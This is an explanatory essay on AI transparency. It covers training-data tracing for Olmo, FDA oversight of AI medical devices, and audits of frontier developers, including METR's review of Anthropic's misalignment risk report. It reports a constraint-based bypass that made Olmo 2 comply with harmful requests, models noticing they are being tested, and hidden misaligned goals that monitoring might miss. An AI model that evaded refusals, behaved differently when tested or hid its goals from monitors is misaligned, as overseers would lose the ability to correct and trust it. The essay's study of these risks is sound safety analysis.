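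The search is fast because Ai2 built an index in advance that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it, somewhat like a dictionary. To look up "space needle was built", the tool repeatedly halves the list, and after about 40 halvings it reaches the place where the phrase belongs. One of the two entries next to that place must give the longest match. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

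### Why a match does not show a cause

Ai2 promises in its announcement of Olmo 3 that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why", but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that it is true.

The caution is justified. Olmo would probably give the same answer about the Space Needle if Ai2 had left the ten displayed documents out of the training data, because many other pages presumably give the same fact in different words. In another example, Olmo solved a competition maths problem, and one step of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data. The match doesn't show whether Olmo recalled that step or worked it out.

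The tool can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with changed variable names. It did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's because each renamed variable broke up the match.

Matches may also be scarce where an explanation matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to Olmo 2's answers to moral questions. Of the text that matched the training data, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, so some of this difference is expected. But the tool is still little help to someone who wants to know why a model answered "no", a word that occurs in millions of documents.

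### Estimating which data caused a behaviour

Training-data attribution tries to estimate which training documents caused a model's answer. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can do that for each of billions of documents. Many methods instead compare the adjustments that training makes to the parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and an answer becomes more likely if the first rises by 3 and the second by 1. Training on document A raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 1. Multiplying the matching adjustments and adding the products gives A a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so A pushed the model towards the answer. Training on document B lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 2. Its score is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so B pushed the model slightly away from the answer.

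Doing this for billions of parameters is expensive. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, scored documents for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Scoring only 5.68 million of 1.26 billion documents took about 37,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, which would cost about $92,500 at $2.50 an hour. The scores for individual documents were still too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged them over 576 categories, such as customer-support texts about literature.

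The averages suggested that Olmo's answers about social situations drew unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. To test this, the researchers used further training to make the model "unlearn" the documents with the highest scores. Its accuracy on the social questions fell by 1.6 percentage points more than when it unlearned random documents on the same topics. The difference was 0.2 points or less for two tests of knowledge, and for science reasoning, accuracy was lower after unlearning the random documents. The method clearly identified influential data for only one of the four abilities, and only at the level of categories. Matlin and colleagues report that the unlearning result held for two other models with public data, though the influential categories differed.

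Attribution works better on preference pairs, which are far fewer. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a fault in Olmo 2. The model refused harmful requests, but complied about 7.6% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They ranked all 378,341 pairs by how much each seemed to contribute to the fault, removed the top ones, and retrained the model.

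| How they chose the pairs | Cost of ranking | Harmful answers, 3,000 pairs removed | Harmful answers, 30,000 pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Comparing parameter adjustments | $320 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Asking another language model to rate how toxic the answers were | $500 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Comparing the model's internal activity | $30 | 5.1% | 2.9% |

Of the three methods, the one that needed the least compute worked best when removing 30,000 pairs but worst when removing 3,000. Even the best result left more than a third of the harmful answers. Reversing the labels on 30,000 pairs, so that training favoured the refusals, reduced the rate of harmful answers to 1.7% but somewhat lowered the model's maths score. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* ran a similar test of several attribution methods on 25,000 of Olmo's training examples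 and reached the conclusion in its title.

Still, removing data and retraining is a real test of traceability. A developer could name the data it holds responsible for a behaviour, and an auditor could check whether removing that data reduces the behaviour more than removing the same amount at random. Anyone with the hardware can run this check on Olmo. Xiao and Aranguri chose Olmo because they knew of no other recent, competitive model whose developer had released what they needed.

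### Traceability without publishing the data

A hospital can't publish its patients' scans, but it can keep records that others can check. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose collecting such records automatically during development. Their tool records where the data came from, how people processed it, and which code and settings produced the model. It also gives the model a verifiable identity, so a hospital can check that it is running the version the developers documented.

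They demonstrated the tool on a model that outlines prostate lesions in MRI scans, using data from over 14,300 patients. This shows that the tool can follow a real medical project, but not that an inspector could use it to catch a false record. To limit storage, the passport covers only the final model, not every training run. An inspector therefore couldn't tell whether the team had tried five versions or 500 before choosing the one with the best score, which affects how far to trust that score.

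*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bundle that developers can share when they can't share a hospital's data. It contains event logs, summary statistics and a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. An inspector with access to the hospital's files could recalculate the hashes and confirm that the bundle describes those files. Imanov and colleagues tried the approach on 498,000 synthetic medical notes, so they have not shown that it works with real records.

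FG-Trac, the system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, is designed to let a person check whether a developer used her data. It replaces her name with a code and logs whether her record was used for training or testing, when it was used in training, and how much it influenced particular predictions. It then hashes each log entry, and keeps combining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair until one is left. The developer puts that hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite.

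If someone alters an entry later, the final hash no longer matches. Checking one entry out of eight takes only three other hashes, and checking one out of a billion takes about 30, which is less than a kilobyte of data. The paper tested FG-Trac on an image-recognition network and a system that combines several kinds of medical data. It reports that the models predicted as well as before and that the overhead was practical.

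Logging takes few resources, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of samples. The influence scores take much more computation, because they require a new calculation for every sample at every chosen checkpoint. A large language model typically reads most of its training text about once, so scoring all of it at ten checkpoints would take very roughly ten times as much of this calculation as training does. A developer of a large model could keep the log and leave out the scores.

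A bigger weakness is that the final hash shows only that nobody has changed the log since, not that the log was complete. If a patient finds no entry for her record, the developer either didn't use it or didn't log it. An auditor could test the log by resuming training from one checkpoint with the logged samples and checking whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. A private developer would have to show her the data, the code and both checkpoints.

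### Objections to publishing everything

Copyright is an obstacle to full openness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted, personal or toxic material in the data easier to find. Ai2 says it doesn't collect paywalled content or text from sites that explicitly forbid it, but authors whose sites don't forbid collection may still object. But publishing Olmo's data also helps these authors, since even a blogger whose site is too small to appear in the EU's public summaries can search it for her own sentences.

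The privacy objection is stronger, because nobody can take back a medical record after publishing it. Logs and hashes are a better option than publication for such data. Developers may also be able to avoid collecting it in one place. Ai2 reports that a Danish project is building on its FlexOlmo design to combine expertise without pooling sensitive data.

Publishing the data could also help people misuse a model. Someone could reverse Xiao and Aranguri's method and relabel the pairs to make Olmo comply with more harmful requests. But anyone with a model's parameters can already retrain it on their own harmful examples, so the published data adds little to that risk. Publishing the full recipe for a frontier model would be more worrying, because it could help others build one. Olmo's release doesn't test that risk, because Olmo lags behind the top frontier models, as Wolfe notes in *Olmo 3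 and the Open LLM Renaissance*.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released models of up to 375 billion parameters with their training data, code and checkpoints. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* quotes its founder, Eric Xing, as saying the release was meant to show that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive". But the release was part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global AI hub, and Ai2 is a nonprofit, so neither organization's example shows that a company could publish its training recipe and still recover its costs.

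Hardly anyone can read trillions of words, but this matters less because researchers search and sort the data by computer. Xiao and Aranguri found the fault in Olmo 2 by grouping similar changes in behaviour and examining the groups. Computing power is a harder limit, since few outsiders can afford 37,000 hours of it. However, Ai2 says that the main training of the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on a single machine with eight chips.

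### What the full record leaves unexplained

Suppose the firm behind the bank's loan network published everything that Ai2 does. A researcher could discover that the training data included few borrowers under 25 and retrain the network to see whether that mattered. The refused applicant could run the network herself with a different income. But the parameters would be as hard to interpret as before, so neither would know how the network turned her record into a score of 0.62.

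Even the link between data and behaviour can remain puzzling. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026) tracked how often Olmo 3's answers included a suspicion that it was being tested. Such remarks became less common after training on preference pairs, even though they appeared more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, which should have made them more common. The post attributed the drop to the overall rate of such remarks in the data. A commenter replied that, at least in a simplified model of this training, only the difference between preferred and rejected answers should matter. The real cause might depend on the questions, or on some other property of the answers that correlated with the remarks. Because the pairs and checkpoints are public, anyone can retrain Olmo on altered pairs to test these explanations.

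## Medical devices: authorising AI systems that cannot be fully explained

Even someone with Olmo's complete record can't explain how its parameters produce an answer. Doctors already use AI systems with the same limitation. Since 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, cardiology or neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA assesses how well a device performs and tries to control how companies build, change and monitor it, but doesn't require them to explain their models' internals. If such controls can substitute for understanding, transparency in medicine could be good enough even if interpretability research never succeeds.

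### What the FDA asks for

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance tests. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device have a separate route, and Class III devices generally need clinical evidence.

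Suppose a company makes software that flags possible bleeding on CT scans of the head, so that radiologists read those scans first. It picks a similar product already on sale for comparison, states that both are for adults in emergency departments, and tests its software on past scans that radiologists have already read. If the software catches 93% of the bleeds and the older product caught 92%, with no more false alarms, the company has good evidence of equivalence. It describes the kind of technology it used but doesn't have to show which patterns in an image set off a warning.

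Explanations do matter for some software that advises doctors, because Congress excluded such software from the definition of a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's final guidance of January 2026 keeps this test. A program that recommends a dose and shows the guideline and blood results behind it may therefore not need FDA review, while one that can't show its reasons needs authorisation, for which the FDA checks its performance.

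Three further controls cover how companies develop and change their devices.

| Control | What it covers | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good machine-learning practice | Data that represent the intended patients, test data kept apart from training data, monitoring in use | Ten non-binding principles, which the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued in 2021 |
| Lifecycle guidance | Managing data and risks, designing the user interface, transparency and bias | Draft since January 2025 |
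| Change plans approved in advance | Which updates a company may make without a new submission | In law since 2022, final guidance since August 2025 |

The lifecycle guidance would most affect what users learn about a device. Its 67-page draft includes examples of how to submit documentation (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In April 2026 MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, still planned to issue a final version. An FDA agenda puts it on the centre's "B-list" of guidance, and AI was again among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

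Change plans are further along. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The maker of the bleed detector might plan to retrain it each year on scans from new scanner models, test each version on the same 1,000 scans plus 300 from the new scanners, and release it only if it still catches at least 92% of bleeds. The FDA would review this plan with the original application, and the company would not need to apply again to release versions that pass. Extending the software to children would fall outside the plan and generally need a new submission.

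A predetermined change control plan is a good example of a threshold for transparency, because the FDA knows beforehand what may change in a device, how the change will be tested and what result counts as a pass. But companies have been slow to adopt these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024 documented one.

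### An examination for generative AI

A chatbot that accepts any question is much harder to test than software that looks for one condition on a scan. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, raises some ideas but does not set policy. In its announcement, the FDA describes a "competency assessment" inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated.

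*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes how this might work. A company would first put its device through standardised tests covering up to ten topics, such as recognising emergencies, staying within its intended scope and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The options range from testing on past patient records, to "shadow" use, in which the software runs but doctors don't see its output, to a prospective study with patients. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence.

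Under an FDA discussion paper, device makers would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Innolitics notes that the FDA would keep these files confidential, so the regulator would learn about training data and known medical failures while doctors might not. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice.

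Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any generative device yet. The Congressional Research Service thought in June 2026 that it hadn't. Innolitics says the FDA cleared one in December 2025 called UpDoc, which uses a language model for the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol. The disagreement may be about whether such a narrow product counts as a generative device.

### What the public documents disclose

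The FDA sees a company's full submission, but doctors, patients and researchers mostly see a public summary. Several teams have counted what these summaries contain.

The most quoted result comes from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, cited in *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026). Of 692 devices, 62 (9.0%) had an FDA document containing a prospective study for surveillance after sale. The review scored each device yes or no, so the figure doesn't show how good the 62 studies were. *The Open-Box Fallacy* describes the 9% in one place as having a study and in another as having a plan. A plan seems the safer reading, since a document written for authorisation can't report what happened afterwards. The figure also leaves out any companies that monitor their devices without mentioning it in the document.

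Other reviews found gaps in the evidence gathered before devices went on sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices listed up to August 2024. About half reported a performance study, and for a quarter the documents stated that none had been done. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that most of those reporting a study design relied on retrospective observational studies. Many summaries also left out patients' demographic characteristics. MedTech Dive reports that training data must reflect the intended patients, but outsiders often can't check whether a company met this requirement.

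These reviews measure what is disclosed, which may not be all the evidence. According to FDA's device-list page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, public summaries leave out much of what applicants may submit. This omission matters less for *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which also searched a clinical trial registry and the medical literature. Of 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025, it linked 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Three (0.2%) had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

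Evidence from devices already on sale is somewhat reassuring. In the review of 691 devices, 5.2% had reports of adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower rates than for devices without AI that took the 510(k) route. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether the FDA's adverse-event database captures the kinds of problem that AI devices cause. A broken pump is easy to recognise and report, but if the bleed detector misses a bleed, the hospital may well record it as an ordinary missed diagnosis.

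### Aspirin and surgeons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works before using it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. In London's view, what matters to a patient is that a treatment works. Choosing a less accurate model because doctors can follow its reasoning leads to more deaths if that model misses more cancers, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) repeats his examples but disputes his conclusion.

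Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that people who demand a full explanation from machines hold them to a stricter standard than human experts. Experts are often wrong about why they reached a decision and can invent a plausible reason afterwards, much as Claude did when it described how it did addition. Yet hospitals employ radiologists even though nobody can trace how they recognise a tumour.

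Building on these arguments, Konrad and colleagues propose that authorities authorise AI for particular uses the way they license surgeons, with tests of competence, monitoring, liability and a way to withdraw permission. They consider evidence about a model's internals useful, but call it the "open-box fallacy" to make such evidence the decisive condition for use. They argue that authorisation should be specific to a use because ability in one task is a poor guide to ability in a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

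The analogy with surgeons has limits. A surgeon's bad habit harms her own patients, but a faulty software update can reach every hospital that uses the product on the same day. That is a reason to monitor software more strictly than surgeons.

### Six conditions applied to the bleed detector

Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions, each scored 0 or 1. The table applies them to a hospital that uses the bleed detector.

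| Condition | What the hospital and the company can show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most real use falls within the authorised purpose | 94% of the scans come from adults, as authorised | 1 |
| Someone can check the outputs | A radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not | 1 |
| Monitoring would detect failures and drift | The company collects complaints but doesn't count missed bleeds | 0 |
| A named party is accountable | The company for the software, the head of radiology for its use | 1 |
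| Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Patients can ask for a second reading, and the hospital records the results | 1 |
| Predetermined triggers can end the use | The head of radiology must switch it off if it catches fewer than 90% of bleeds in a quarter | 1 |

The average is 0.83, but under their rule the lowest score decides, so this use gets no authorisation. The rule makes sense in this example because nobody counts the missed bleeds, so nobody would know when to apply the switch-off trigger, however strict it looks.

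The hospital can fix this with little extra work, because its radiologists already read every scan and can record each bleed the software missed. Suppose they see 200 bleeds a quarter. If the software still catches 93% on average, it will fall below the 90% trigger of 180 catches by chance in about 4% of quarters. If its real rate has dropped to 85%, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner, it will fall below 180 in about 97% of quarters. The alarm works without any knowledge of how the network recognises a bleed, though examining the model's internals might help explain why the rate fell.

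But the rule leaves the hardest choices open. A condition scores 1 if it is present and "sufficiently documented", which has the same problem as the AI Act's "sufficiently transparent". Someone must still decide whether 94% of use within the authorised purpose is enough. Konrad and colleagues rate existing rules for medicine high on three of the conditions, medium on appeals and withdrawal, and low on monitoring. Because the rule is yes-or-no, someone must also decide whether medium passes.

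A strict version of the rule would also have blocked 630 of the 692 devices, if the absence of a surveillance study from their documents really meant that no monitoring took place. Some of those devices probably help patients, so London's warning about lost benefits applies to them as much as to accurate models that nobody can explain. A regulator could reduce the loss by giving existing devices a deadline to start monitoring.

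### The case for models that doctors can understand

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the assumption that a model must be opaque to be accurate. In 2019 she argued that simpler models often do as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful, structured entries, as medical data often do. Understanding a model also helps its developers notice mistakes and improve the data, which can make the model more accurate. She would allow an opaque model in high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable one matched its accuracy.

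A well-known case supports her. Caruana and colleagues (2015) built an interpretable model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively and they had done better. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have sent away patients who needed that care. The pattern would have made the model more accurate on past records, where it held, but a doctor who could read the model would see the problem.

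The FDA's usual procedure, 510(k), doesn't include Rudin's test. A company compares its device with one already on sale, which may be just as opaque, and not with the best interpretable alternative. Adding the second comparison would be reasonable for a risk score with 20 inputs. It would be harder for images, where neural networks have generally performed best, although Rudin and Joanna Radin cite image models that became more interpretable without losing much accuracy.

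Hatherley and colleagues defend doctors' preference for systems they can understand, even if those systems are somewhat less accurate, because a prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. They cite research in which experts kept rejecting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes, especially if they found the algorithm opaque. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 100 bleeds. An opaque system flags 90 of these, but the doctors accept only 60% of its warnings, so they catch 54. A more understandable system flags 80, the doctors accept 85% of its warnings, and they catch 68.

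The numbers are invented, and the effect could go the other way, since explanations can make people over-confident in a model that is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues are also sceptical of explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. Highlighting a region of a breast scan, for example, gives a doctor who disagrees with the result little reason to change her mind. Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accuracy, because accuracy in tests doesn't guarantee better health, but they don't want to ban opaque systems.

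The device record supports them on this point and weakens London's analogy. Aspirin's mechanism was unknown, but patients could feel its effect. Only three of 1,357 AI devices had a study of patient outcomes, so for most of them nobody has publicly shown the benefit that was supposed to make an explanation unnecessary.

### A drug stays the same, software doesn't

Trial results for lithium still apply because the tablets contain the same substance that was tested, whereas software may be on its fourth version since the study. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the expectation that it will stay largely unchanged. An update can also come from outside the device's manufacturer, if the developer of a general-purpose model changes the version a medical chatbot runs on.

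Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues (2025) note in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* that critics have long found device rules too lenient compared with the rules for drugs. So the comparison with drugs may suggest more protection than device patients get.

Software has one advantage over drugs because a company can rerun old tests on a new version within hours. Innolitics proposed to the FDA that companies repeat their tests every night to catch unannounced changes. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because it would save its clients money. It could work if the monitoring were a binding condition with a trigger like the hospital's 90%. But monitoring is the control with the weakest public record,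 and it would be a mistake to accept weaker evidence before sale in exchange for a promise to monitor.

### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues also cite *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment in which a model's internals contained far more information than its answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available model, was given 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1%. A probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity, scored 98.2%, a gap of 53 points.

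The first percentage is the share of hazards that the answers caught, whereas the second is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. On the same measure, the probe classified 96% of all 400 cases correctly and the answers 70%.

Some of the gap also comes from the researchers' scoring. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the share of hazards caught rose to 72.9%, and the gap as Basu and colleagues calculate it fell to 25 points.

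The probe's score also doesn't prove that the model understood the hazards. The probe scored 96% at the model's first layer, almost as high as at its best layer, so it may partly respond to the wording of the cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A detector that only told the two sources apart would score about 83%.

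Basu and colleagues then tried to use internal information to correct the answers. One method used Steerling-8B, a model designed to work through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can adjust. The others used Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the concepts most linked to the hazard (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising 20 learned features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
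| Pushing activity at layer 22 towards its pattern in correct detections | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same at layer 23, with a stronger push | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting randomly chosen concepts in Steerling worked about as well as adjusting the relevant ones. With the best method, Qwen caught 80 of 144 hazards, up from 65, but these counts don't show whether the method also caused more false alarms.

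Konrad and colleagues conclude from the experiment that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it, so a regulator shouldn't treat understanding as permission to deploy. The results fit that view, but they come from two small models and one task, and the researchers trained the learned features on only 400 cases. Basu and colleagues didn't try retraining the models, which might work better. A probe also shows only that information is present in the model, much less than the step-by-step account that attribution graphs aim for.

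Defenders of interpretability can cite the same probe as a success because it detected hazards that the model's answers missed. Outsiders with only black-box access could not have used this method. Basu and colleagues suggest using such a probe as an independent alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, without trying to correct the model. Internal inspection would then be part of the monitoring that Konrad and colleagues require. A hospital would first have to test the alarm on its own patients' messages, because only 12 of the 200 real messages in the study contained a hazard.

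## Outside audits of frontier developers: assurance levels and METR's review of Anthropic

A hospital can count the bleeds its software misses and switch the software off when it misses too many. Developers of frontier models can't manage their worst risks this way, because even one catastrophe would be unacceptable. They have to argue beforehand that a catastrophe is unlikely, and much of their evidence is secret. An outside auditor can examine that evidence and publish a conclusion. The public's trust in that conclusion should depend on what the auditor saw, how she checked it and who could stop her from publishing.

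### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The level describes how confident the auditor is in her conclusion, so she could reach a high level and still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

The researchers want the levels to rule out audits whose findings are accurate for what the auditor examined but not for the company as a whole. An auditor might test the public chatbot while the company's staff use a stronger, unreleased model with fewer restrictions. The company might change the system after the audit, for instance by loosening a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still contribute to harm as part of an agent that chains many small steps. A company might also protect its public service well but store the model's parameters carelessly, so that a thief could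 run the model without any safeguards. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions and uses its computing hardware.

At level 1 (limited assurance), the auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system. She can send prompts to several versions of it, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. She interviews key staff, and the company gives her an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards and written statements about how it trained the model, which she takes largely at face value. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. She would miss abilities that take more skill to draw out, and any training run the company didn't mention.

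Level 2 (moderate assurance) takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. Besides the models' answers, the auditor sees information such as the scores the models give to each possible next word. She also gets samples of logs, records of how the company divided up its computing power, reports of past incidents and records of release decisions. She reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one in use. She can then detect sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results. But she assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her, so she could miss a secret training run or a long-running effort to hide a problem.

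At level 3 (high assurance), the engagement lasts for years. The auditor has white-box access to every model, monitors the company's systems continuously and can examine anything that concerns her. She can catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, because training uses hardware that she can account for. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days of computing in a 90-day quarter. If its records cover only 8.2 million, the missing 800,000 could hide a training run that used 20,000 chips for 30 days (600,000 chip-days). Idle or broken chips could also explain the gap, so she would have to check. She still assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring, or collusion between several parties, could defeat her.

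Level 4 (very high assurance) assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. The researchers had arms-control treaty verification in mind and think this level might be needed for an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently selected teams would inspect buildings without warning, interview staff at short notice and use hardware that can prove what it computed. They could detect hidden training runs and selective disclosure, as far as the verification technology allows. They would still have to assume that nobody had tampered with the hardware before delivery and that the cryptographic tools had no unknown flaws. They could also miss a completely new method of evasion.

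| Level | Example of a conclusion | Estimated cost | Prospects in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| 2, moderate | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
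| 3, high | The auditor can see all major training runs, and no undisclosed run exceeded the agreed size | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Hardware checks confirm that the company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible, possibly late 2027 |

The researchers call the costs very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include, for example, any company that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

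The researchers decline to say which level is enough for which system. More confidence costs more, and whether it is worth the money depends on how severe the risk is, how much people rely on the claim and how much a company could gain by cutting corners. They think it is too early to turn these factors into a rule, and they want the thresholds to change as evidence accumulates. As with IEEE 7001, someone else has to choose the level. But a frontier developer that had only assessed itself would fall below the researchers' minimum.

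### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has reviewed several reports by Anthropic on the risks of its own models. The researchers who proposed the levels count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at level 1. For that review, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report along with other non-public evidence, and METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

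In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report covering February to mid-July. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developer didn't intend.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities (claim 1) and expects little harm from known misalignment (claim 2). Hidden misalignment is harder to rule out, but Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe form that pervades its behaviour (claim 3), and expects little harm from forms that appear only in particular circumstances (claim 4). It thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or circumstantial misalignment (claim 5), but is less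 sure that they would stop a model with the pervasive kind (claim 6). It also argues that it has considered enough of the ways harm could happen (claim 7), and that there is little risk from someone deliberately building a hidden goal into a model (claim 8).

This is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step, and an auditor can examine the steps separately. Claim 3, for example, rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic says that each kind makes severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

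The strength of the combined evidence depends on how independent its parts are. For example, if two checks each miss a hidden goal 30% of the time, both will miss it 9% of the time when their failures are unrelated, but up to 30% of the time when the same thing fools both. A model's ability to recognise tests is an obvious possible cause of shared failures, because it could have misled Anthropic about earlier models as well as current ones. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors but isn't an outside opinion.

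### What METR concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

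The reasons for a conclusion matter as much as the conclusion, because they determine how long it will stay true. One reviewer might think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. Another reviewer might think there is only a 0.5% chance of a hidden goal but a 20% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, which, with the same safeguards, also gives 0.05%.

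Then the company trains a stronger model, and both reviewers put the chance that it is capable enough at 80%. The first reviewer's risk estimate rises to 4%, while the second's rises to 0.2%. METR's agreement with Anthropic resembles the first reviewer's. A reader who knew only that METR agreed the risk was low could easily apply that conclusion to a later model, for which METR's main reason might no longer hold.

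In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led them to this view, so readers of that report couldn't have reached it themselves. The review gave readers useful information about the withheld examples, but they still couldn't check them.

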